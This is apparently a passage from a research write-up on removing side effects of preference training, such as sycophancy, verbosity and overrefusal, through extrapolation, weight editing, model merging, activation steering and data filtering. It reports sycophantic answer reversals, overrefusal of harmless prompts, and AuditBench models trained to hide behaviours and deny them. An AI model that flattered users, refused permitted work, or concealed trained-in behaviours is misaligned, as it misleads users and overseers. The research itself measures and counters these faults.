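where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the logits of the reference model and the trained model. Liu and colleagues write $\lambda$ for $1+\alpha$.

The token-by-token version is only approximate because it doesn't use the weights of the full answers that could follow each token. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin an answer with token A or token B. Only one answer can follow A, and its weight $\exp(r/\beta)$ is 2. Two equally likely answers can follow B, with weights of 3 and 1. The average weight is 2 in both cases, so the trained model still begins with each token half of the time. With α at 1, the exact formula squares the weights. A's average becomes 4 and B's becomes 5, so answers should begin with B 56% of the time. The token-by-token method keeps B at 50% because the reference and trained models give the same probabilities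 for the first token.

For a small update, extrapolating weights should have roughly the same effect as decoding-time realignment. Applying the first-order argument to the logits replaces $f(\theta)$ with $h$ and turns the approximation for $f(\theta_2)$ into the expression inside the softmax. ExPO therefore approximates decoding-time realignment, which in turn approximates an ideal model with a smaller β. Weight extrapolation takes less compute to use, because decoding-time realignment has to run two models for every token. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids running both by training a single model to reproduce their combined probabilities.

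### How closely this matches retraining with a smaller β

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training models at several values of β and comparing them with realigned versions of one model trained at β = 0.1. In the simplest test, a small T5 model wrote summaries and earned a reward only for keeping them between 40 and 50 tokens long. As $\lambda$ increased, the realigned and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar length. Summary quality, as judged by Google's PaLM 2, declined in both. Extrapolation thus reproduced both the gain in reward and the damage from optimizing a bad reward.

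The second test used Reddit posts, a learned reward model and values of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10. PaLM 2 generally judged the realigned and retrained models similarly, even for $\lambda$ above 1. But as $\lambda$ increased, the two models diverged in how often they assigned the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. Models with similar overall win rates can still behave differently in other ways, so the match might not hold for sycophancy or refusals.

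In a third test, the model had to rewrite arguments for and against a policy as prose without adding content. At $\lambda = 2$, the example answer contained fewer invented claims than at very low $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 5$, the model copied the arguments word for word and added stray text. These are individual examples, but they show how too much amplification can turn a useful change into a different fault.

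How far an update can usefully be extrapolated depends on the model. Liu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 with Zephyr 7B and found that the released model, at $\lambda = 1$, already had close to the best MT-Bench score. For the same model, Zheng and colleagues used a search to select an α of 0.1, the smallest among the twelve. Extrapolating logits worked better than extrapolating weights in this test.

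At $\lambda = 0.5$, the MT-Bench score was still close to its peak. Liu and colleagues then retrained the model at the equivalent setting, β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23, compared with the original's 7.37, but did better on maths problems. If a side effect had grown steadily up to the released model, moving back along the line would remove a large part of it with only a small loss in chat quality, smaller than the loss from extrapolation.

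### Rare behaviours can grow far out of proportion

The fixed proportion in the first-order argument can be badly wrong for behaviours that are very rare at first. The clearest examples come from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Its method exposes unwanted effects of training before release, using the same logit formula as decoding-time realignment.

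In the first case, the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. They then gave the model an unrelated prompt from someone fed up with their husband. A judge model rated about 1 in 10,000 answers harmful. With α at 0.3, the share rose to 1 in 30.

Extending a straight line from zero would have predicted 1.3 harmful answers in 10,000, but the measured rate was about 250 times higher. Some acceleration is expected because amplification multiplies the odds of a rare answer instead of adding a fixed amount to its probability. The sampling method probably contributed too, because at each token it discarded the least likely options, which made up the last 5% of probability. A harmful opening could therefore be almost impossible to sample until amplification made it likely enough to escape that cutoff. The judge may also have been strict, since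 one of the answers it labelled harmful advised the user to try building a friendship with the husband first.

A second case shows that amplification can reveal the effects of a training run early. Goodfire asked OLMo 2 1B to say something harmful about a birthday party before, during and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Before this training, the model refused all 50,000 times. After the full run, it complied about 1 time in 100. After only 5% of the run, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified model complied 1 time in 25.

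Here α was 20, which makes the difference in logits 21 times as large. If that difference had grown steadily during training, amplifying it at the 5% mark would have roughly matched the difference at the end of the run. Instead, the amplified model complied about four times as often as the fully trained one. Amplification predicted the direction of the change but overestimated its size. Goodfire expects this, and recommends the method for finding behaviours, not for estimating how common they are.

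The first case used supervised fine-tuning on partly bad data, and the second used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A third case, in which amplification made a deliberately planted behaviour 100 times as common, also used fine-tuning. None of the three involved preference optimization. The formula works on any pair of models, so one could use it on a DPO update, but these figures don't show how much that would amplify sycophancy or refusals.

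### What extrapolation might do to sycophancy and refusals

The closest evidence on sycophancy comes from experiments that varied its strength in other ways. Blank and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs, and Yang and colleagues steered models' activations along a sycophancy direction at several strengths. Neither experiment extrapolated a preference update, and steering along one direction targets sycophancy instead of amplifying everything that training changed.

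The first-order rule's predictions would be easy to test, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are public. When the user objected without naming another answer, Olmo 3 abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers before DPO and 31.6% after. Linear extrapolation with α at 0.5 predicts about 41%, and the same calculation in log-odds gives about 45%. Tülu 3's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%, and both calculations predict a further fall to about 5%. If extrapolation made both models more sycophantic, the first-order rule would be wrong for Tülu 3, perhaps because DPO also changed its weights in ways that favour agreement but have little effect at the update's original size.

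The only example involving refusals comes from Liu and colleagues, who asked realigned versions of Zephyr 7B how to make a fake credit card. At $\lambda = 0$, the model gave instructions, and at $\lambda = 1$, it strongly advised against the idea. At $\lambda = 10$, it still refused, but its sentences were starting to become incoherent. Because the request was harmful, refusal was the intended effect, not overrefusal. The example suggests that extrapolation can strengthen a refusal, and it might also strengthen a tendency to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

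The direction could easily differ for another model. Zephyr learned from UltraFeedback, which was also used in the DPO stage that made OLMo 2 1B refuse far fewer harmful requests. A plausible reason for the contrast is that the OLMo model already refused many such requests after SFT, while Zephyr's SFT checkpoint answered this request. Extrapolating the OLMo update might reduce overrefusal but also make the model even more willing to help with harmful requests.

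## Can wanted and unwanted changes be separated in the weights?

Researchers can weaken some unwanted behaviours by editing a model's weights directly, often with little loss of its other abilities. This has worked most clearly on behaviours they had deliberately trained into a model. Side effects of ordinary preference training are harder to isolate because they come from the same comparisons as the improvements.

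Here, a side effect is separable if removing part of the weight difference $\theta_1 - \theta_0$ reduces the side effect and preserves the gain. The removal must also work better than applying less of the whole update, which usually shrinks both.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has only two weights and preference training changes them by $u = (1, 0.5)$. Quality improves along the direction $w = (1, 0)$, so the gain is $u \cdot w = 1$. The side effect grows along another direction $v$ of length 1, and its size is $u \cdot v$. Projecting $v$ out of the update removes it:

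$$u' = u - (u \cdot v)\,v$$

If $v$ is at 90 degrees to $w$, the side effect is 0.5 and the projected update is $(1, 0)$, which removes the side effect and keeps the whole gain. If the angle is 60 degrees, the side effect is 0.93 and the projected update is about $(0.53, -0.31)$, so the gain falls from 1 to 0.53. The lost gain is the side effect times the cosine of the angle, or 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47.

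Even at 60 degrees, projection works better than shrinking the update. Applying 53% of the original update gives the same gain as projection but leaves a side effect of 0.50.

Someone who knows both directions can choose an update that has the full gain and no side effect. When the directions are 60 degrees apart, that update is $(1, -0.58)$. The update has to be larger when the directions are closer together, and at 10 degrees it would be about five times as long as the original.

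All of this assumes that the effects of different weight changes simply add up, which is roughly true only for small changes. Suppose the gain is $x + 0.4xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the changes in two weights. Changing $y$ alone does nothing, but removing it from the update $(1, 0.5)$ lowers the gain from 1.2 to 1.0, a loss of 17%. If the update is twice as large, the loss is 29%. Real networks have many such interactions, because each layer works on the output of the one before. Separation should therefore get harder as the update grows.

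### Subtracting an unwanted behaviour

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, popularized the idea of adding and subtracting weight changes. They fine-tune a model on some task and call the resulting weight change $\tau$ a task vector. To weaken a behaviour, they fine-tune a copy of the model to show more of it, then subtract that copy's task vector from the original model:

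$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau$$

They choose $\lambda$ on held-out data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and measured 1,000 outputs from each version of the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
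| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained directly against toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtraction reduced toxicity more than training on clean comments did, with less damage to the model's predictions, as measured by perplexity. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not only its size. Perplexity is a crude check, though, and wouldn't show whether a chat model had become less helpful.

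A toxic model's task vector may also contain changes that any fine-tuning would produce, and subtracting those could do harm. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) compares the toxic vector with vectors from other models and subtracts only the part unique to it. Accuracy on control tasks fell more slowly when the comparison included more models, and fell most with only two vectors. This fits the geometric example, where the harm from removing a direction depends on how much it overlaps with the gain.

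Treating weight changes as simple vectors has limits here too. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced fine-tuned image models with linear approximations. These were significantly less accurate than the real models when several task vectors were added, so addition in the real models relies partly on nonlinear effects. But the approximations did better at subtraction, which suggests that nonlinear effects make it harder to remove one task without harming others. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that interactions between added vectors can produce behaviour that a linear model would not predict.

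### Steering refusal with two opposed models

Contrastive weight steering (Fierro and Roger, 2025) cancels the general effects of fine-tuning in another way. It trains two copies of a model to behave in opposite ways and uses the difference between their weights. If one copy's weights change by $s + b$ and the other's by $s - b$, where $s$ is the shared effect of fine-tuning and $b$ is the effect of the behaviour, the difference is $2b$.

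*C-ΔΘ* tested a version of this on refusals, which makes it possible to check for overrefusal. It trained one copy to refuse a set of harmful prompts and the other to comply with the same prompts, then added the difference to the original model. A broad edit changed the output matrices of all the feed-forward layers. A narrow edit changed only the parts of those matrices that an earlier analysis had linked to refusal, less than 5% of the model's weights. With Llama 3.1 8B and requests related to crime, the results were:

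| Edit | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 1.2% |
| Broad | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Narrow | 83.6% | 2.6% |

The narrow edit produced nearly as much of the wanted refusal as the other edit, with far less overrefusal. It changed the model's scores on general knowledge, maths and instruction following by only about one point each. The advantage in overrefusal did not extend to hate speech, where the same model refused only about 1% of harmless prompts after either edit.

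Across six models and five categories of harm, the narrowly edited models refused 0.6 to 12.8% of harmless prompts. These rates are low partly because *C-ΔΘ* capped overrefusal when choosing the strength of each edit. The comparison with the broad edit is fairer, since *C-ΔΘ* tuned the methods to refuse similar shares of harmful prompts. The harmless prompts were probably easy, as the unedited models refused at most 1.4% of them.

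So at least for some requests, a model can learn to refuse more harmful prompts without refusing many more harmless ones, if the edit is confined to the right weights. But this experiment added a behaviour that two models had been trained to show or avoid. Removing overrefusal from an existing preference update is a different problem and might require editing different weights.

### Averaging different layers by different amounts

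In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied an unwanted effect of the preference update itself, the loss of older abilities. As they trained a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model for higher reward, its reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

One comparison of remedies for abilities lost during RLHF included early stopping, penalties on weight changes and low-rank training. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave nearly the best trade-off between reward and lost abilities throughout the range tested. Averaging moves back along the same line that extrapolation extends, so by itself it can't change the update's direction.

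They then averaged different layers by different amounts, which can. They divided the model into an input, a middle and an output block, and applied a separate share $\gamma_k$ of the update to each:

$$\theta^{[k]} = \theta_0^{[k]} + \gamma_k\big(\theta_1^{[k]} - \theta_0^{[k]}\big), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3$$

When Lin and colleagues averaged only the input block and left the other two fully trained, both the reward and the older abilities improved. Part of the update in those early layers evidently did harm without helping the reward. They suggest that early layers learn features useful for many tasks, such as good representations of words, and that averaging these layers therefore combines useful features from both models.

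The full method fixes the average of the three shares and searches for the combination with the highest reward. On a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained with DPO, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. Translation improved by 0.7 points and common-sense reasoning by 0.2. These gains are small, and the 1.2-point gain on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions could partly be noise. A second Zephyr model gained only 0.2 points in win rate but 1.3 in reading comprehension. Dividing the model into six or nine blocks worked slightly worse than three, probably because the search overfitted to the reward.

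Lin and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, verbosity or overrefusal, but their method would be easy to adapt. One could, for example, search for the shares that minimize how often the model abandons correct answers while keeping the length-controlled win rate constant. Searching for the highest reward, as they did, might increase verbosity, for the same reason as in the search for the best α.

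### Mixing models trained on different rewards

Another approach is to separate the objectives before training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different rewards, all from the same SFT checkpoint, and averaged the results. For summaries, one reward favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy. With two trained models, the mixture is

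$$\lambda\,\theta_A + (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_B$$

Changing $\lambda$ changes the balance between the rewards without further training. The mixtures scored above the straight line between the two models, so an equal mixture kept more than half of each model's advantage.

The mixed models were also about as good as models trained directly on weighted combinations of the two rewards. Rame and colleagues measured the area between the best available trade-offs and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for mixing and 0.340 for direct training. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for mixing and 1.186 for direct training. Mixing takes much less compute, because direct training requires a new run for every balance a developer wants to try.

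Rame and colleagues attribute this success to the shared starting point, which keeps the trained weights close together. Their proof that it should work covers only a simplified setting, which they consider reasonable when the weights stay close. This is another reason to expect large updates to be harder to mix cleanly.

A developer could use the same approach to control verbosity, by training one model for quality and another for concise answers, then mixing the two. But mixing can't remove a side effect that both models share. Suppose training on each of two rewards improves a different quality by 10 points and adds 100 tokens to the average answer. By the first-order rule, a half-and-half mixture gains 5 points on each quality but still adds 100 tokens, because the shares add up to one. Reward models trained on similar human judgements might all favour long or agreeable answers, and mixing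 the models trained with them would not remove that shared effect.

### Perpendicular updates can still interfere

The angle between two updates might predict whether they will interfere. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were usually close to perpendicular, except when the tasks were similar, such as recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing photographed digits. Adding two of these vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separate models on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2%.

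Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, had a much worse result with two updates that were also nearly perpendicular. They fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to grade how harmful medical prompts were, on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. The cosine between the two updates was 0.011. They then averaged the two models' weights:

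| Model | Prompts graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |

The averaged model lost most of its ability to grade prompts and was less accurate than random guessing. The refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update in every layer, which probably contributed to the loss. But when Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on as little data as the grading model, the average of the two still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. Averaging also halves each update, and halving the grading update might have been enough to cause the loss.

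The refusal figures are more encouraging. The averaged model kept 88% of the increase in refused jailbreaks but only 62% of the increase in refused harmless prompts. The grading model, which refused almost nothing, may have lowered the second figure more than the first. Both updates came from supervised fine-tuning, so a preference update might behave differently.

A cosine near zero is weak evidence of separability. In a space with a billion dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so two updates with a cosine of 0.011 are nearly perpendicular but still hundreds of times more aligned than chance would produce. The angle between updates also does not measure curvature, which can make two perpendicular changes affect each other.

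### Do different behaviours use different weights?

Separation would be easy if preference training changed only a few weights, and different ones for each behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) provides some support for the first condition. It compared released models from before and after their final training stages, and found that DPO left 81% of the weights in Tülu 3 8B and 95% in Tülu 3 70B effectively unchanged. SFT left only 6 to 15% unchanged in the models the paper examined.

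They also repeated a DPO run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The result was almost identical to the original, and slightly better on average across five tests. But the changed weights were spread across nearly all layers, so there was no small region to restore to its earlier state.

Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.00002 is rounded away. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remeasured sparsity with a test designed for this format and found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, depending on the model. When they raised the learning rate so that fewer changes were rounded away, most of the sparsity disappeared.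 They did not test DPO, but the same rounding applies to DPO models stored in this format.

Different training runs also tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and training methods, and also found more overlap than expected by chance. They conclude that the starting model largely determines which weights change. If so, wanted and unwanted changes may often share weights simply because training tends to change those weights.

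Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, are more optimistic about DPO. DPO's gradient for a preference pair depends on the difference between the gradients for the two answers, so much of it cancels when the answers share text. In models with up to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were close to zero, compared with 4 to 20% for SFT. They then trained GPT-2 models on comparisons that favoured helpful answers and measured how much the resulting update would affect comparisons that favoured harmless ones. By this measure, DPO caused 17 to 35 times less interference than SFT.

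That ratio probably overstates the difference. The DPO gradient includes the factor β and the SFT gradient doesn't, so with β at 0.1 the measured interference would be ten times smaller even if the directions overlapped just as much. A second measure, which avoids this problem, is the overlap between the two tasks among the 1% of weights with the largest average gradients. It was 11 to 19% for DPO and 49 to 55% for SFT. Chance would give about 0.5%, so even DPO's overlap was substantial. Merging the helpful and harmless versions of the larger GPT-2 model also reduced performance about a quarter as much with DPO as with SFT.

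Helpfulness and harmlessness had separate training sets in this experiment, but verbosity usually has no training set of its own. If a preferred answer is both more accurate and longer than the rejected one, a single gradient pushes the model towards both accuracy and length, so there is no separate verbosity update to remove.

### Is a behaviour concentrated in one direction?

Another possibility is that a behaviour depends on one pattern spread across many weights. Any change $\Delta W$ in a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

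$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 a_1 b_1^\top + \sigma_2 a_2 b_2^\top + \dots$$

The singular value decomposition splits the change in a layer's weights into a sum of parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each part responds to one pattern $b_i$ in the layer's input and adds one pattern $a_i$ to its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. If a side effect were mostly in one part and the gain mostly in the others, deleting that part would remove most of the side effect and keep most of the gain.

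*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* kept only the strongest part of each weight change to make hidden behaviours easier to find. It tested this on AuditBench's 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The method worked much better than earlier ones on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but was barely better than the baseline on models that had learned from conversation transcripts. How concentrated a behaviour is in the weight change therefore seems to depend on how the model learned it.

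In reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the strongest part of the weight change seems to produce most of the gain. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, kept only that part and discarded the rest. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the instruction-following score fell from 78.2 to 74.6 and the safety score from 77.4 to 73.2. Safety also fell in three of the other four models, but rose from 45.2 to 66.1 in the fourth, a Llama model whose training had included supervised fine-tuning.

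Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker parts of the update help preserve the model's other abilities. But they also scaled up the strongest part until it was as large as the whole original update, so some of the damage may come from that amplification rather than from losing the weaker parts. If the strongest part had made up 4% of the update's squared size, for example, this scaling would have made it five times as strong. Either way, keeping only the strongest part did not separate the gain from the damage.

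Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* provides the most direct evidence on sycophancy, though it applies the decomposition to a model's full weights instead of to an update. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, weakening the strongest direction in a single feed-forward matrix made the model less sycophantic when it had to choose between answers. Noël's companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening the same direction increased sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts. The method failed on Mistral 7B, where sycophancy seems to be spread over many directions.

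These are large effects, and reasoning also improved in one small Gemma model, but strong edits weakened other abilities in some models. Because the method edits the finished model, it can also remove sycophancy that was present before preference training. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in the models they tested was already present by then. Removing that too may be more useful to a developer than undoing only the preference update's contribution, but it doesn't show whether the update's gains can be separated from the sycophancy it adds.

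### From implanted traits to ordinary side effects

Much of this evidence comes from training a trait into a model on purpose, which produces a fairly pure example of that trait. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses such examples to score an unknown fine-tuning update, comparing it with reference updates from purely harmful and purely non-harmful training. The score, computed from the weights alone, closely followed the harmful content of the training, with a correlation of 0.99 in the best setup.

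Side effects of preference training may be harder to find. *AuditBench* (2026), which introduced the set of models, acknowledges that its implanted behaviours may be easier to detect than behaviours that emerge more diffusely. It also found that results from models trained on synthetic documents often did not hold for models trained on transcripts or with KTO, a relative of DPO. For sycophancy, *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) found that a single direction in one model's activations accounted for only about 30% of the effect of an instruction to be sycophantic.

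The Olmo 3 experiments by Blank and colleagues show why a pure example of an unwanted change can be hard to obtain. Swapping the preference labels nearly eliminated sycophancy on their main test, but it also taught the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers. Subtracting the weight difference between the models trained on the original and swapped labels would therefore remove much of the intended gain along with the sycophancy.

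One could instead train a separate model to be sycophantic and subtract its update from the DPO checkpoint. This would work well if training for sycophancy changed the same weights, in much the same way, as the sycophancy that DPO introduces by accident. A good test would measure sycophancy and answer quality after the subtraction and compare the results with those of a model that keeps a smaller share of the DPO update. It should measure sycophancy both when users push back on an answer and when they state an opinion.

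The effect of a successful edit may not last. Developers can build some changes to a model's activations into its weights, as *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) does to reduce false refusals. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) trained models further after edits of this kind and found that the original behaviour could largely return. The further training reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and never more than 2%, so the behaviour must have returned through other changes in the weights. Developers who continue training an edited model therefore need to test for the side effect again.

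## Can the side effect be removed in the activations, the data or the objective?

Changes to the activations, the data and the objective have each partly worked, but on different side effects. Adding a length term to the DPO objective kept answers short without a clear loss in win rate, and an extra training stage that changes a model's activations reduced overrefusal. Sycophancy is harder to remove. Researchers can steer it in the activations, but filtering the preference data did not remove it, and the penalty recommended in theoretical work has not been tested in training.

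### A trait as a direction in the activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. To find the direction of a trait, one collects activations $h$ from texts that show the trait and from texts that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

Adding $c\,w$ to the activations while the model generates text should strengthen the trait if $c$ is positive and weaken it if $c$ is negative. This technique, called steering, does not change the weights, so a developer can switch it off.

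Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In their simplest prompts, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 or, correctly, 6, and asks what the model thinks. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion.

In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.07, though they moved somewhat closer in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The model evidently represents agreeing with a mistake differently from agreeing with a fact, even when it repeats the user's answer in both cases. Part of that difference may come from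 a general representation of whether a statement is true.

Steering along one direction mostly did not affect the other behaviours. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in parentheses.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 3.9 (0.0) |
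| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Because sycophancy rates started near zero, these experiments increased sycophancy rather than reducing it. Removing it from a model that already has a lot of it would be a harder and more useful test. Sycophantic and genuine agreement were also less separable on realistic material. In multi-turn conversations, steering towards sycophantic agreement added 0.14 position reversals per conversation, while steering towards genuine agreement added 0.10. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not measure overall answer quality, so we can't tell whether removing sycophancy this way would preserve the gains from preference training.

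Still, the result matters for steering against sycophancy in general, because a direction computed from mixed examples can shift several behaviours together. Subtracting it might make a model less willing to confirm correct claims by the user, or it might reduce false agreement without reducing flattery.

A direction that detects a trait may not control it well. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that one earlier probe detected sycophancy in the activations but had limited success in steering it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a trait's direction changes when a prompt gives the model a different persona, so a vector taken from the default assistant may work less well under other personas.

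### Steering during training

Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, automate the search for trait directions, including one for sycophancy. Developers can also use them during training by adding the unwanted trait's vector to the activations, rather than subtracting it, and then removing it afterwards.

A simple calculation shows why this could help. Suppose the training data pull the activations a distance $t$ along the trait's direction. The weights can learn to supply a shift $a$, and steering supplies $c$. If the loss is

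$$(a + c - t)^2$$

then it is lowest at $a = t - c$. Without steering, the weights learn the whole shift. With $c = t$ they learn none of it, and the trait is absent once the steering stops. If $c$ is larger than $t$, the weights learn to push the other way.

In Anthropic's experiments with supervised fine-tuning, steering during training limited the growth of unwanted traits and preserved general ability better than steering the finished model did. The effect is harder to predict with DPO, because its loss depends on the margin between two answers. A vector that raises the probability of both answers equally would cancel out, so it would not reduce how far training shifts the weights toward the trait.

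### Refusal directions differ more than their effects

Refusal seems to have a different structure from sycophancy. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, refusals of incomplete requests and overrefusal. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet steering towards refusal along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. At the reported strength, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model refused at least 92% of both with every direction. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Some directions produced safety warnings, for example, and others confused requests for more information.

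This is probably because the directions share components. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject.

Warranted refusal and overrefusal may still be separable. Most of the directions came from comparing prompts that call for a refusal with ordinary harmless ones, so they capture refusal in general. Finding a direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless look-alikes would need a different comparison. Also, at strengths where a model refuses nearly everything, no direction could appear selective.

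### Separating look-alikes before safety training

Lu and colleagues tried to create that missing distinction with contrastive refinement, a short training stage before safety tuning. It is meant to weaken the carry-over from harmful prompts to harmless look-alikes, and it uses 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and 500 harmful prompts. The loss pulls the activations of prompts from the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, giving the most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. They apply the loss at a middle layer and freeze the layers after it.

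They then applied the same supervised safety tuning as before. The table compares models with and without the extra stage. The win rate is against the model without that stage, so 50% means no difference.

| Model | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27% → 2% | 28% → 17% | 72% → 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34% → 7% | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% | 45.8% |
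| Llama 3 8B | 21% → 7% | 41% → 15% | 93% → 91% | 46.0% |

The harmless prompts in the refinement stage came from XSTest, so OR-Bench is the fairer test. Overrefusal on OR-Bench fell by more than half in the two larger models, and safety barely changed. Adding the same prompts to the ordinary safety-tuning data worked much less well.

However, answer quality fell. The two larger models lost slightly more comparisons than they won, and Llama's score on one set of science questions dropped from 45% to 39%. Steering activations at run time gave Qwen 2.5 7B the same refusal rate on OR-Bench, but a win rate of only 35.7%. Contrastive refinement therefore kept most of the gain, and more of it than steering did.

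Lu and colleagues also followed the smallest model through safety tuning. Without refinement, its willingness to answer XSTest's harmless prompts dropped sharply as it became safer, but with refinement that willingness stayed high throughout. This pattern would be desirable with a larger update, though the prompts came from the refinement stage and the tuning was supervised. It is unclear whether the separation would hold through a long DPO run.

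### Tracing a behaviour to particular preference pairs

If a side effect comes from a small number of preference pairs, a developer can remove those pairs and retrain. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), tested this on a problem that arose naturally in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had refused at the SFT checkpoint, if they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. In one example, compliance rose from 0% to 95%.

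Their method compares two kinds of vector computed from the SFT checkpoint's activations. The behaviour vector is the activations for the DPO model's answer minus those for the SFT model's answer, averaged over 150 prompts that show the problem. The vector for each preference pair is the activations for the preferred answer minus those for the rejected one. A high cosine similarity between the two suggests that the pair teaches the behaviour. The top-ranked pairs made sense, since in most of them the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

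Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model from the SFT checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78% but slightly reduced maths performance. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing, compared with about $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a model judge. Both alternatives worked less well at this number of pairs.

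A third approach dropped every pair with an answer from any of four models, out of the 20 that had written the data. This cut the behaviour by 84%, but it probably removed far more data than the filter, which removed 8% of the pairs. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include an answer from at least one of the four.

Filtering seems to have preserved much of the intended gain, since performance on maths and instruction following hardly changed. But chat quality was not tested, and according to the appendix, filtering and swapping both slightly increased overrefusal. One possible reason is that pairs that teach a model to comply with harmful requests also teach it to answer harmless requests that resemble them.

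### Why the same filter failed on sycophancy

Blank and colleagues applied this method to the rise in sycophancy during Olmo 3's DPO stage, but removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs did not reduce it.

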